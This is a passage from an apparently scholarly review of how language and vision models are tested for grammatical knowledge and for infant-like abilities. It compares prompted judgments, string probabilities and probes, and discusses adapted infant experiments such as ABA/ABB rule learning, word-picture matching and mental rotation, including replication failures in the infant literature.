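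Later work suggests that the "yes" bias is not a general property of language models. Bhatt and Ivanova (2025), in *Estimating and Correcting Yes-No Bias in Language Models*, asked 16 open models from four families yes-no questions about everyday facts and situations. Their bias score is the number of "yes" answers minus the number of "no" answers, divided by the number of questions, so it runs from −1 (all "no") to +1 (all "yes"). On this scale, the three models of 2023 together would score about +0.49. When asked without instructions or examples, all four families leaned towards "yes" on one set of questions, but three of the four leaned towards "no" on the other. Models trained to follow instructions were less biased on average than the base models they came from.

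Bhatt and Ivanova corrected this bias by using 80% of the questions to measure how much a model favoured one answer, then subtracting that amount on the remaining 20%. This removed nearly all of the bias and raised accuracy slightly on average. But the correction works only if the experimenter knows how many answers should be "yes" and can read the model's probabilities for both answers.

### The same sentences scored by probability

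Hu, Mahowald and colleagues reanalysed the experiment in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions* (2024). They objected that the question tests both whether a model knows the grammar and whether it knows what "grammatically correct" means. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that used the same words as far as possible and differed only in the grammatical feature at issue. They then measured the probabilities that davinci2 and davinci3 gave to both sentences in each pair.

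By this measure, both models scored at or near 100% on seven of the eight phenomena. The exception was centre embedding, where one clause sits inside another that sits inside a third, as in "The cheese that the rat that the cat chased ate was mouldy". The ungrammatical versions leave out a verb, such as "ate", and readers often don't notice the omission. The people in the original study got only 47.1% of these sentences right.

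The probabilities also predicted which sentences people would accept. The more surprising a sentence was relative to its counterpart, the fewer people called it grammatical, with a correlation of −0.74 for davinci2 and −0.67 for davinci3. Some of the people's supposed errors may not have been errors. For example, 43% accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the original study counts as ungrammatical. Some participants also accepted every sentence with "themselves" referring to one person, which is normal usage for many speakers.

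Finally, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues gave the models the same instructions as the people, who had to press C for correct or N for not correct. Previously, the models could reply however they liked. With the new instructions, the bias disappeared in every model except davinci2. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but two newer models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, scored higher than the people by the original study's answer key.

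The results for the two davinci models are the clearest evidence in the dispute. On nearly the same sentences, the models' accuracy was close to chance when they were asked for judgments and close to perfect when their probabilities were measured. At least for these models, bad answers did not mean that the probabilities failed to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences.

### One cut-off for all sentences

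The critics replied in the same issue of the journal, in Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024), *Reply to Hu et al*, and later at greater length. They made three objections.

They argue that success on a single task does not establish a general ability, since a model can give correct answers without having that ability. They add that their own claim was equally narrow, because it concerned three models' judgments of particular phenomena, not whether models can learn grammar at all.

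They also object to the word "human-like". Hu, Mahowald and colleagues compared models' probabilities with people's judgments, because nobody can directly measure the probability a person assigns to a sentence. The correlation between the two might arise only because the sentences people accept are also more common in the training text.

Their most important objection is that the two groups faced different standards. People judged one sentence at a time, while the models were scored on ranking two. The critics argue that a model that can tell good sentences from bad only by comparison already differs from people. They also argue that if probability reflects grammaticality, some level of surprisal should separate the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones.

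They looked for such a cut-off in the data of Hu, Mahowald and colleagues. The best possible one classified 60% of the sentences correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3. They repeated the analysis with 13 open models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, on both these sentences and BLiMP, and found accuracies between 55% and 61%. For the two original models, the results by method are as follows:

| | davinci2 | davinci3 |
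| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked about each sentence | 59% | 56% |
| Best single cut-off on surprisal | 60% | 58% |
| Compared with a matched sentence | Near 100%, except for centre embedding | Near 100%, except for centre embedding |

The critics also examined the raw answers to the repeated question. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues had counted a reply as correct if it ended in the letter C, even when the rest was an invented sentence about meeting John and Karen. When the critics counted all such replies as wrong, people were again more accurate than both davinci models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 still did better, but the test sentences had been online for some time by then, so these models might have had them in their training data. Their good scores are therefore weaker evidence than the contrast within the davinci models.

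The cut-off analysis has its own weakness, which is that it uses the total surprisal of a sentence, and this grows with every word. One of the grammatical test sentences, about a manuscript that a student was studying, has 26 words. "Gary still perhaps drives to work" has six and counts as ungrammatical. No cut-off is likely to classify both correctly, however good the model's grammar is. Dividing by length would help but not solve the problem.

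### Why a cut-off fails

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) gave the formal answer in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?* They start from the point that a sentence can be improbable because people seldom want to express its message or because it contains an error. "Cordelia went to the store herself" is grammatical, but few people are called Cordelia. "\*He went to the store herself" has an ordinary message but contains an error. A model that gives the second sentence a higher probability hasn't necessarily failed to learn how "herself" works.

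Let s be a string of words, m the message that a writer wants to express, and g a variable that is 1 if the writer follows the grammar and 0 if the writer makes an error. The probability of the string is a sum over all the ways in which it could have come about:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m), summed over every m and both values of g

The paper assumes that each message has exactly one grammatical form. "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" therefore count as two messages. Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε. At each step there are K possible errors, all about equally likely, so each additional error multiplies the probability by ε/K. If no much more probable message lies within reach of a few errors, the sum reduces to two approximations:

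log P(grammatical string) ≈ log P(m)

log P(string with one error) ≈ log P(m) − log(K/ε)

In a well-matched minimal pair, m is the same in both lines, so it cancels out. The remaining difference, log(K/ε), is the penalty for the error.

The paper illustrates this with the eight strings made by combining "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives a lower probability to "The moons emerge" than to "\*The moon emerge". An example with invented numbers shows how the framework explains this. The message about one moon has a probability of 1 in 1,000, and the message about several moons has a probability of 1 in 100,000. If ε is 5% and K is 3, since any of the three words could be wrong, an error divides the probability by 60.

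| String | Most likely message | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The moon emerges | One moon | 1 in 1,000 | 10.0 |
| \*The moon emerge | One moon, with an error | 1 in 60,000 | 15.9 |
| The moons emerge | Several moons | 1 in 100,000 | 16.6 |

The ungrammatical string is more probable than "The moons emerge" because people on Earth usually talk about one moon. Its log probability is 5.9 bits lower than that of "The moon emerges", which has the same message.

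The example also shows that a one-word difference is not enough for a minimal pair if the ungrammatical sentence looks more like a slip in expressing a different message. "The moons emerge" and "\*The moon emerge" differ in only one word, and the paper includes them in its count of minimal pairs in this small set. They would not meet its stricter definition, which requires a shared message.

The failure of the cut-off follows from the same two approximations. Take a random grammatical sentence with message m₁ and a random ungrammatical one with message m₂. The grammatical sentence is more probable only if

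log P(m₁) − log P(m₂) > −log(K/ε)

The right-hand side is a fixed, fairly small number, but the left-hand side varies as much as how common messages are, and some are billions of times more common than others.

Suppose an error always adds 6 bits of surprisal, and the surprisals of the messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 bits. Every grammatical sentence then has a surprisal 6 bits lower than its ungrammatical partner, so the model gets 100% of the minimal pairs right. But a random grammatical sentence has a lower surprisal than a random ungrammatical one only 61% of the time, and the best single cut-off classifies just 58% of sentences correctly. These figures are invented too, but they resemble what the critics found. Since a model that ranks every pair correctly can still do little better than chance with a cut-off, a low score on the cut-off test is almost no evidence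 of whether the model has learned the grammar.

### Testing the framework

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. They used GPT-2 and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 for English and two smaller models for Chinese.

One prediction was that the two sentences in a minimal pair would have similar probabilities, because they share a message. Across pairs, the log probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences did correlate strongly. The correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings were less alike, as measured by a separate program. These results are only modest support, because the two sentences share most of their words and almost any account of sentence probability would predict a correlation.

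The second prediction matters more. If the message cancels out within a pair, the difference in log probability should match the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. It did in both languages, for sentences from linguistics journals and a Chinese textbook that people had rated one at a time. The match was weaker for less similar pairs in English, but not clearly so in Chinese.

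Finally, they predicted that probability could be poor at separating grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the sentences are unpaired. They measured how often a random grammatical sentence scored higher than a random ungrammatical one, where guessing would give 50%. No model exceeded 75%, even with corrections for length and word frequency such as SLOR. The same models got about 80% of minimal pairs right. The corrections help because they remove some of the variation between messages. In the invented example, reducing the standard deviation from 15 to 4 bits would raise the accuracy of the best cut-off from 58% to 77%.

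The framework justifies comparing minimal pairs, but it doesn't show that any particular model has learned a rule, since a model can also pass by using the kind of shallow cues that hand-written rules exploit. It also lets defenders of a model blame any failure on a badly matched pair, because nobody can observe the probability of a message directly. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues suggest that tests using the loosely matched sentences from journals and a textbook, which Vázquez Martínez and colleagues recommend, may underestimate what models know. They may be right, but this needs to be checked for each set of sentences. The program that measures similarity of meaning is a first attempt at such a check.

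Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) took the criticism further in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, which tested eight open models, some with 32 billion parameters. They started with 50 ordinary sentences such as "John was craving a glass of cold water" and changed the ending. "Cold beer" is merely less common, "cold tears" is odd, "cold laptops" makes no sense and "water cold" is ungrammatical. They reasoned that if surprisal measured grammaticality, the ungrammatical ending should raise it most. The nonsensical endings consistently raised it more than the ungrammatical ones did, and the odd endings raised it about as much.

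They compare surprisal to a diner's grimace, which doesn't show whether the food has too much salt or too much oregano. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues would expect the same result, because people hardly ever want to say that John craves a glass of cold laptops. Although their titles suggest more disagreement, both sides accept that high surprisal by itself is no evidence that a sentence is ungrammatical. They still disagree about whether a carefully matched pair can isolate the effect of grammar. The experiment with John's drink does not settle that, because its nonsensical sentences change the message, which a good minimal pair keeps the same.

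### Does a model need the pair?

The critics' best remaining argument is that people can judge a single sentence, while testing a model requires comparing two. But the need for a pair may come from how the model is measured, not from the model itself. A speaker who calls "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" grammatical has already set aside how unlikely anyone is to say it. A model's raw probability still includes that unlikeliness, so the experimenter uses a second sentence to remove it.

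Two studies from 2026 tested this by looking at a model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes on the way to its probabilities. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 English sentences and made damaged copies by inserting, deleting or shuffling words. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the originals from the copies using only the hidden states, then tested it on sentences with quite different errors. With Gemma 2, the probe scored a random grammatical sentence from BLiMP higher than a random ungrammatical one 79% of the time, compared with 58% for probability. On the Dutch set where probability reached 63%, the probe reached 73%, despite being trained only on English. The probe was worse than probability at telling plausible sentences from implausible ones, so it was not just measuring how likely the message was.

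A classifier trained on examples might supply some of the ability it is meant to detect, so Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used a very simple probe. They averaged the hidden states of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences separately, subtracted one average from the other, and classified each new sentence by its position along the resulting direction. They fitted the probe to sentences from linguistics journals and a textbook and tested it on BLiMP's 67 sets. It worked on 13% of the sets for the smallest of 25 models, which had 14 million parameters, and on 94% for Qwen3-14B, which had a thousand times as many.

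Li and Kim also checked whether the probe was only detecting improbable sentences. They fitted it to unusually improbable grammatical sentences and unusually probable ungrammatical ones, so that probability would be a misleading cue. Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

These results are evidence against the claim that a language model represents nothing like grammaticality separately from likelihood. They do not show that models judge single sentences as well as people do, and in both studies accuracy was generally lower on single sentences than on pairs. It is also unclear whether a model uses information about grammaticality when it writes or answers a question, since a probe can find information that the model does not use.

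Comparing a model's probabilities with people's judgments requires evidence that both measure the same construct, as does comparing an infant's looking time with an adult's answer. For well-matched sentence pairs, the correlations between probabilities and people's ratings provide such evidence, which partly answers the critics' doubt about the comparison too. The critics' alternative explanation, that acceptable sentences are simply more common, is harder to maintain because the sentences in each pair are similar and many of the grammatical ones are rare. But the correlations do not show that the same process produces both the probabilities and the judgments, so "human-like" is too strong a word for them.

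### Models that keep their probabilities secret

Asking for judgments is often the only way to test the leading commercial models, because researchers can't measure their probabilities directly. In 2023, OpenAI stopped letting users obtain the probabilities of arbitrary tokens from one of its GPT-3.5 models. Hu, Mahowald and colleagues could not measure GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 directly either, so they asked the models for judgments, a method they had criticised.

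Asking a model for judgments is a better option than it was, because the gap between this method and measuring probabilities narrows in larger models. But a model may answer correctly without drawing on the knowledge it uses to write. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) compares models' probabilities with their answers to prompts, including one that asks which sentence the model would be more likely to produce. It concludes that the answers are not reports on the model's own knowledge.

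*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) gives two interpretations of this. One is that a model's judgments, even when right, are irrelevant to studying the knowledge it uses to generate text. The other is that they show another, equally real part of its knowledge of language. The appropriate interpretation depends on the claim being tested. Researchers need good answers from a model to show that it can check a student's grammar, but good probabilities to show that next-word prediction can teach agreement.

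Asking a model for a judgment sometimes gives a higher score than measuring its probabilities. *Evaluating Pragmatic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests scalar inferences, such as the step from "some of the guests left" to "not all of them left". Across nearly all its models and settings, prompting gave higher scores than direct measurement. However, the study counts every "true" answer as correct, so a model with a bias towards "true" would score well without drawing any inference. In 2023, a bias towards "yes" had the opposite effect, making models look worse than they were.

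Questions that offer two sentences have a similar problem, because a model may favour whichever comes first. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) presents every pair in both orders and reports how often the choice stays the same. Hu and Levy averaged over both orders, so a model that chooses by position alone scores 50%. Reporting consistency as well distinguishes such a model from one that guesses at random.

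An experimenter who has only a model's written answers can still recover some of what its probabilities would show. Asking about the same sentence many times, each time in a new conversation, gives an estimate of the probability of "yes". Comparing the estimates for the two sentences in a minimal pair cancels a general tendency to say "yes". The ten repetitions in the 2023 study could have been used this way if each sentence had had a matched partner. But the estimate is still the probability of an answer to a question, not of the sentence itself. If it differs reliably within new, well-matched pairs, the model is sensitive to the difference between the paired sentences. If it does not, the model may lack the grammar or may only be unable to answer questions about it, and nobody outside the company can tell which without access to the model's probabilities.

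## Tests adapted from the infant laboratory

A seven-month-old can't answer questions in words, so infant researchers mostly measure looking. To run such a test on a language model, a researcher has to decide which of the model's internal quantities corresponds to looking. Dupoux uses the term "task interface" for a function that turns a model's internal states into a response.

### Four ways to measure what infants know

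Habituation tests rely on boredom. The experimenter shows an infant the same thing repeatedly until the infant looks at it less, then shows something new. If the infant looks longer at the new thing, it has noticed the difference.

The head-turn preference procedure measures how long infants listen to different kinds of speech. In the usual arrangement, described in *ManyBabies 3* (Visser, Geambasu and colleagues, 2026), the infant sits on the lap of a caregiver, who hears a masking sound through headphones. A light or screen comes on at one side, and when the infant turns towards it, speech begins to play. The speech stops when the infant has looked away for two seconds, or after 15 seconds at most. If infants listen longer to one kind of speech than to another, they can tell the two apart.

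To test whether toddlers know a word, researchers show them two pictures, say "Look at the dog!", and measure the share of time the toddlers spend looking at the dog. In a violation-of-expectation experiment, infants see an event with either a possible outcome or an impossible one, such as an object going behind a screen and coming out as its own mirror image. If infants look longer at the impossible outcome, this suggests that they expected the possible one.

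| Method | Measured in the infant | Inferred | Typical stand-in in a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Habituation | Recovery of looking after a change | The infant can tell old from new | Distance between the internal representations of old and new |
| Head-turn preference | Listening time for two kinds of speech | The infant can tell them apart | Difference in probability or loss |
| Looking at a named picture | Share of looking at that picture | The infant knows the word | Score for how well each picture matches the word |
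| Violation of expectation | Extra looking at the impossible outcome | The infant expected something else | Loss, or mismatch between prediction and outcome |

Internal representations are a network's hidden states. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces, and for a language model it is the average surprisal of the text.

Each entry in the last column adds a linking assumption to the one that infant researchers already make. A longer look can mean surprise, interest, confusion or preference. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* (McMillan, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) states that infant tasks rarely distinguish between these. Surprisal is unambiguous, but it corresponds only to surprise.

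### Telling speech sounds apart

The ABX test measures whether a model distinguishes two speech sounds. The model receives three recordings: A might be "bat", B "bit", and X another recording of "bat". The researcher computes the distance d between the model's representations and counts the trial as correct if

d(A, X) < d(B, X)

The score is the percentage of correct trials over thousands of such triples, and guessing yields 50%.

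Räsänen (2026) reviews the results of this test in *Computational modeling of early language learning from acoustic speech and audiovisual input*. The main results come from STELA, a model that learns from sound without transcripts. One of its networks learns to predict its own representations of upcoming speech. A clustering program then sorts these representations into a limited set of units, and a second network learns to predict the next unit, much as a language model predicts the next token.

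Marvin Lavechin and others trained versions of STELA on 50 to 3,200 hours of English or French audiobooks. The model scored 75% on the ABX test in its training language after 50 hours and just over 81% after 3,200. It always did better in that language than in the other one, an advantage that infants also develop. But its score in the foreign language kept rising too, whereas infants get worse at foreign sounds during their first year. This mismatch is weak evidence against the model, because its score covered every contrast in the foreign language, while infant studies mostly use a few contrasts that the infants' own language lacks.

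More seriously, the advantage for the native language disappeared when the researchers replaced the audiobooks with recordings from devices that children wore at home. Some of it came back when they helped the model separate speech from other noise and one speaker from another. The original success therefore depended partly on clean recordings, and the failure may come as much from difficulty isolating each speaker's speech as from poor learning.

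The ABX test also avoids some difficulties of testing infants, because it measures distances directly in the model's representations. An infant may hear a difference but, perhaps from boredom, look equally long at both lights. A model's score of 81% therefore has no direct equivalent in infants.

María Andrea Cruz Blandón and others tried to close this gap in 2023 by comparing trends instead of scores. They pooled many infant studies to estimate how an ability changes with age, tested a model on the same sounds, and treated the amount of speech it had received as its age. In a later study they gave models "prenatal" speech, filtered to resemble what a fetus hears. This changed how the models developed but did not make them more like infants overall.

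### Words, invented words and short sentences

*BabySLM* (Lavechin, Sy and colleagues, 2023) applies the minimal-pair method to words. A model passes if it gives a real word, such as "cookie", a higher probability than an invented one, such as "kootie". The test has more than 90,000 pairs for 18,000 words from transcripts of speech around children, all spoken by a synthesiser in ten voices. Within a pair, the invented word is as likely as the real one to have the more common sounds and sound pairs, so a program that only counted pairs of sounds would do no better than chance.

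A second part has 10,800 pairs of very short sentences that cover six points of grammar. One pair is "The good mom" and "The mom good", and another is "The prince needs the princess" and "The prince need the princess". Guessing gives a score of about 50% on both parts.

| Model | Training input | Real words (%) | Grammatical sentences (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| STELA | 1,024 hours of speech from home recordings | 49.5 | 50.3 |
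| STELA | 128 hours of parents and children talking | 56.8 | 50.3 |
| LSTM | The same 128 hours as phonemes | 75.4 | 55.1 |
| LSTM | The same 128 hours as written words | – | 65.1 |
| BabyBERTa | 5 million written words of speech to children | – | 70.4 |

The three middle rows are the most informative, because the conversations are identical and only their form differs. A transcript tells the model which stretches of sound count as the same word, and an infant has to discover this. When a model learns grammar from a child-sized amount of text, it has therefore solved an easier problem than a child does. (The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since STELA also differs from the LSTMs in design.)

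Clean recordings helped here too. With 1,024 hours of audiobooks, STELA improved strongly on words but reached only 52.8% on sentences. In the later experiments that Räsänen reviews, it got almost 63% of word pairs right after 3,200 hours. Lavechin and colleagues estimate that the American three-year-olds who hear the most speech have heard about 3,000 hours. Children of that age already hold simple conversations.

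No child has taken the BabySLM test, so it is unclear what a child would score. A three-year-old does not know 18,000 words and would presumably fail many of the pairs. The benchmark compares models' knowledge, but a score of 63% could be closer to a toddler's than a score of 95%.

### Matching words to pictures

*DEVBENCH* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compares models' responses with children's. Its seven tasks are for vision–language models, which learn from captioned pictures and can score how well any picture matches any text. One task uses looking times from 197 children aged 18, 24 and 30 months, who saw two pictures and heard the name of one.

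To compare a score with a look, Tan and colleagues convert the model's matching scores m into probabilities:

P(picture i) = exp(β mᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β mⱼ)

They then compute how far these probabilities are from the children's shares of looking time h, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σᵢ hᵢ × ln(hᵢ / P(picture i))

D is zero when the two distributions are identical. For each comparison, they choose the value of β that minimizes the average divergence. This is sensible because a toddler who knows the word "dog" still spends some time looking at the other picture, and a low β similarly spreads the model's choices across both pictures.

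In an invented example, children look at the named picture 70% of the time for "dog" and 55% for "lamp". A model that cannot match words to pictures has an average divergence of 0.044 from the children's figures. A model that favours the right picture by the same margin for both words does best by assigning 62.5% to each, which lowers the divergence to 0.012. A model with a margin about four times as large for "dog" can match both figures and reach zero. Most of the improvement comes from favouring the right picture, and the rest from matching how much harder children find "lamp" than "dog".

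On the real looking data, seven general-purpose models had divergences between 0.008 and 0.014, while the eighth, CVCL, had 0.060. CVCL is the only one trained on a child's experience, using video from a head-mounted camera and transcripts of the speech. This realistic input did not make it respond like a toddler, but it also had far less training data than the others, about 600,000 images against 4 million or more.

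Across the benchmark, more accurate models tended to resemble people more closely. The example suggests that some of this is built into the measure, since people mostly choose the right picture too. That explanation fits less well with the result of another task, in which 1,780 people aged three and over picked one of four pictures to match a word. Weaker models were closer to younger children, and stronger models were closer to older children and adults. One model, OpenCLIP, went through the same sequence during training.

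CVCL scored highest on one task, which uses the looking times of 73 infants aged 4 to 14 months who saw pairs of pictures without any words. The similarity between its representations and the infants' looking was 0.138, while the other models ranged from −0.104 to 0.031. These figures are all low, but the reliability of infant data limits how high they can be. McMillan and colleagues report that the same infant often responds differently when tested again, and that testing more infants does not make the measure more reliable for any one of them. If an infant measure had a reliability of 0.2, even a perfect model's correlation with it would average only √0.2, or about 0.45.

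### A new word for a new object

When children see a ball and an unfamiliar gadget and hear a word they don't know, they tend to assume the word names the gadget. Psychologists call this mutual exclusivity, because the child acts as if each object had only one name. *Visually Grounded Speech Models for Low-Resource Languages and Cognitive Modelling* (Nortje, 2024) tested for it in a model that learns from spoken words paired with pictures.

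Nortje trained the model on a set of familiar words and objects, then gave it a spoken word from outside that set and two pictures, one of a familiar object and one of an unfamiliar object. The picture with the higher matching score counted as the model's choice. Every version of the model favoured the unfamiliar object. The bias was strongest when both the hearing and vision components had already learned from unlabelled speech and images. Nortje compares this earlier learning to a child's experience before word learning starts.

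A child and a model may match a new word to the unfamiliar picture for different reasons. The child may reason that a speaker who meant the ball would have said "ball". The model has no speaker to reason about, and training of this kind lowers the match between each familiar picture and every word except its own. It does not do this to an unfamiliar picture, so the model may choose that picture for this reason alone. A fair test also needs trials with familiar words, since a model that always chose the unfamiliar picture would otherwise pass.

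Nortje then added Dutch, French, or both to the English training words. This strengthened the model's mutual exclusivity bias, whereas children who grow up with several languages show a weaker one, presumably because they learn that an object can have more than one name. Nortje calls the result preliminary, but it suggests that the model's bias has a different source from the children's. A single test of whether the bias exists would have missed this difference, which emerged only because Nortje varied a factor that also affects children.

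### ABA and ABB

The best-known use of an infant experiment against neural networks dates from 1999. Gary Marcus and colleagues played seven-month-olds two minutes of artificial speech made up of three-syllable sequences. Some infants heard the pattern ABA, as in "ga ti ga", and others heard ABB, as in "ga ti ti". All then heard both patterns with new syllables, such as "wo fe wo" and "wo fe fe". Fifteen of the 16 infants listened longer to the pattern that was new to them, by 40% on average. They could not have relied on which syllables tend to follow which, because the test syllables were all new.

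Two further experiments tested simpler explanations. In the earlier experiment, the consonants in the ABA sequences had happened to go from voiced to unvoiced and back, so infants might have learned that pattern instead. When the syllables were changed, 15 of 16 infants again listened longer to the new pattern. The infants might also have noticed only that ABB contains an immediate repetition and ABA does not. The last experiment therefore compared ABB with AAB, which both contain an immediate repetition, and all 16 infants listened longer to the new pattern.

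Marcus concluded that infants learn "algebraic" rules, which relate variables and hold for any syllable, and that simple recurrent networks of Elman's type cannot learn them. In a network with a separate output unit for each syllable, for example, the unit for "ga" learns during training to switch on after "ga ti". "Wo" is never the right answer during training, so its unit learns only to stay off. After "wo fe", nothing in the network favours "wo", however well it has learned the training sequences.

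Mark Seidenberg and Jeff Elman replied the same year with a simple recurrent network that they had first trained to report whether each syllable was the same as the one before. The network could then distinguish the two patterns in new syllables. Infants also have earlier experience to draw on, since they have been listening for months before they come to the laboratory. Marcus objected that the first round of training had supplied the rule from outside, because labeling each syllable "same" or "different" already meant applying the rule.

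The two sides agreed on what the networks did but disagreed about what should count as a failure. Marcus required a network to extend the pattern to new syllables without any training on sameness. The infants had met a weaker standard, a difference in average listening time, and did not have to predict a syllable. They could tell ABA from ABB just by detecting immediate repetitions. In one experiment, newborns distinguished ABB from sequences without any repetition, but did not distinguish ABA from those sequences. Even telling ABB from AAB requires only noticing whether the repetition comes early or late.

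The limitation that Marcus described is also specific to a particular kind of network. Transformers can learn a general operation that copies an earlier item from the input, so his argument does not apply to today's language models.

### The replication of the syllable experiment

For more than 20 years, researchers in this debate took the infants' success as given. Then four Dutch laboratories repeated the second experiment with the original recordings and 96 infants, and found no sign of rule learning. Visser and colleagues followed with a study across 30 laboratories in 16 countries. They recorded new syllables that would sound distinct in many languages, tested 839 infants between 5 and 12 months old, and included 650 of them in the analysis.

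These infants listened about equally long to both patterns. The confidence interval runs from about 3% more listening to the new pattern to about 2% less, compared with 40% more in 1999. Only one of the 31 samples showed a significant effect. Age, exposure to several languages and the method of measuring looks made no detectable difference. One laboratory mistakenly played the syllables for four minutes instead of two, and its infants showed no effect either. The narrow confidence interval is better evidence than the study's Bayes factor of about 30 in favour of no effect, which is hard to interpret because it depends on assumptions about how large an effect might be, and the analysis left that size almost completely open.

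The result does not prove that infants cannot learn such patterns, because the new syllables came from natural speech and the old ones from a synthesiser, and only 19 infants matched the original group in age, language and method. But it removes the standard the networks supposedly failed to meet. By Dupoux's criterion of overlapping results, a network that treats ABA and ABB alike would now match seven-month-olds. Marcus's argument about what such networks can learn is still valid, but applying it to people now requires evidence from adults or other infant studies.

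### Novelty, familiarity and two minutes of exposure

In the 1999 experiment the infants preferred the new pattern, but in other experiments infants have preferred the familiar one. Visser and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 91 studies of rule learning, in which infants preferred novelty by an average of 0.25 standard deviations. The results of individual studies ranged from a large preference for novelty to a large preference for familiarity. A preference in either direction shows that infants can tell the patterns apart, so a researcher who does not predict the direction in advance has two chances of a positive result. Visser and colleagues committed to predicting a preference for novelty before they collected data.

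Tests of models are stricter than tests of infants because they nearly always require a preference in one direction, for the correct sentence. After training on up to eight hours of transcribed conversation, the word-based LSTM in the BabySLM study scored 45% on sentences, slightly below chance. Pairs that test the order of noun and verb lowered its score, because common word combinations favoured the wrong sentence. A trigram model showed the same dip. Preferring the wrong sentence counts as a failure on the model's test, but infants who reliably listened longer to "The says dragon" than to "The dragon says" would get credit for telling them apart.

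The length of exposure is harder to translate. An infant hears 48 short sequences in just under two minutes, after months of ordinary experience. For a model, the months could correspond to its general training and the two minutes to a little further training on the sequences. Or the researcher could put the sequences in the model's input and measure the surprisal of the next one, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The two procedures test different abilities, so a model could pass one and fail the other. The dispute over Seidenberg and Elman's network was partly about how much a network may learn before the experiment begins.

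### Helpers and hinderers

The puppet experiments, in which infants reached for the shape that had helped a climber up a hill, show how long an infant result can remain in doubt. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* recounts that the group that suspected infants were responding to the climber's bouncing also tried a version in which it bounced in both the helping and hindering scenes, and the infants' choices then split evenly. Hamlin (2015) replied in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* that the direction of the climber's gaze was decisive. In the critics' version, infants may not have understood that the climber was trying to get to the top.

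Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the preference. In a related puppet show from 2011, 75% of nine-month-olds chose the puppet that helped to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice to replicate this result. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment again with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of 32 infants reached for the helper.

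*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* (2026) found that infants looked longer at the helper in a scene with a ball. The paper suggests that looking may be less noisy than reaching, which gives only one response per infant, and that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill scene.

McMillan and colleagues, Hamlin among them, write that the null result from the 37 laboratories is difficult to interpret. Infants may have no such preference, the procedure may not reveal it, or something else, such as the pandemic, may have interfered.

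This uncertainty affects any model test based on the original experiment. Tan and colleagues mention a benchmark that turns well-known child development experiments into written questions for language models, without comparing the answers with data from children. If such a benchmark included the puppet experiment, the expected answer would be the helper. A model that chose the helper would agree with the 2007 paper but not with the results from the 37 laboratories.

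### A model as a check on an infant test

Models can also show that an infant test does not measure what its designers intended. Aubret and Triesch (2025), in *Re-assessing the evidence for mental rotation abilities in children using computational models*, did this for mental rotation, the ability to imagine an object turning. Adults take longer to decide whether two pictures show the same object when one is rotated further from the other, as if they were turning the object in their minds.

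The infant version of the mental rotation test uses habituation. Infants watch an unfamiliar object made of cubes swing back and forth through 240 degrees. They then see either the same object or its mirror image move through the remaining 120 degrees. Infants as young as three months look at the two for different lengths of time, and researchers have taken this as evidence of mental rotation.

Aubret and Triesch simulated the experiment with a vision network that has no means of rotating anything step by step. It had learned from about 219,000 videos of everyday objects filmed from all sides. They took its representations of the habituation views i and the test views j, and computed the similarity sᵢⱼ of every pair. They then tried two definitions of familiarity:

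Average: F = mean of sᵢⱼ over all pairs

Maximum: F = largest sᵢⱼ among all pairs

The model counts as preferring the mirror image if the mirror image has the lower F. With the maximum rule, it consistently preferred the mirror image when the gap between the habituation views and the test views was at most 20 degrees, which covers the usual infant experiments. At such small gaps, the last habituation view and the first test view are almost the same picture, so finding the closest match is enough to produce the preference.

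With larger gaps, the preference reversed, because the mirror image now resembled the earlier views more than the object itself did. Infants in one experiment had shown the same reversal, looking longer at the mirror image when the gap was 1 degree and at the original object when it was 54 degrees. The experimenters had explained this as a switch from preferring novelty to preferring familiarity. The simulation produces the reversal without such a switch, because the model always favours whatever is less similar to what it has seen. Other reversals of preference in infant research could have equally simple causes, but researchers would need a measure of similarity to find out.

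Aubret and Triesch also simulated a violation-of-expectation experiment, in which a toy on a turntable rotates under a cover and reappears at a possible or an impossible angle. The model estimated the rotation directly from the views before and after, and the researchers compared this estimate with the true rotation. For everyday objects, the estimate was nearly always closer to the true rotation when the outcome was possible. With the cube objects and a mirror image as the impossible outcome, the method failed for rotations above about 10 degrees.

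The simulations show that infants could pass these tests without mental rotation, but they don't establish whether infants do so. The result depends on using the maximum rule, because the average rule did not reproduce the infants' preference. Aubret and Triesch favour the maximum rule partly because it fits the infants' behaviour. They acknowledge that the network had more experience with objects than a young child, but comparing the images pixel by pixel, which requires no training, produced a similar pattern in the habituation task.

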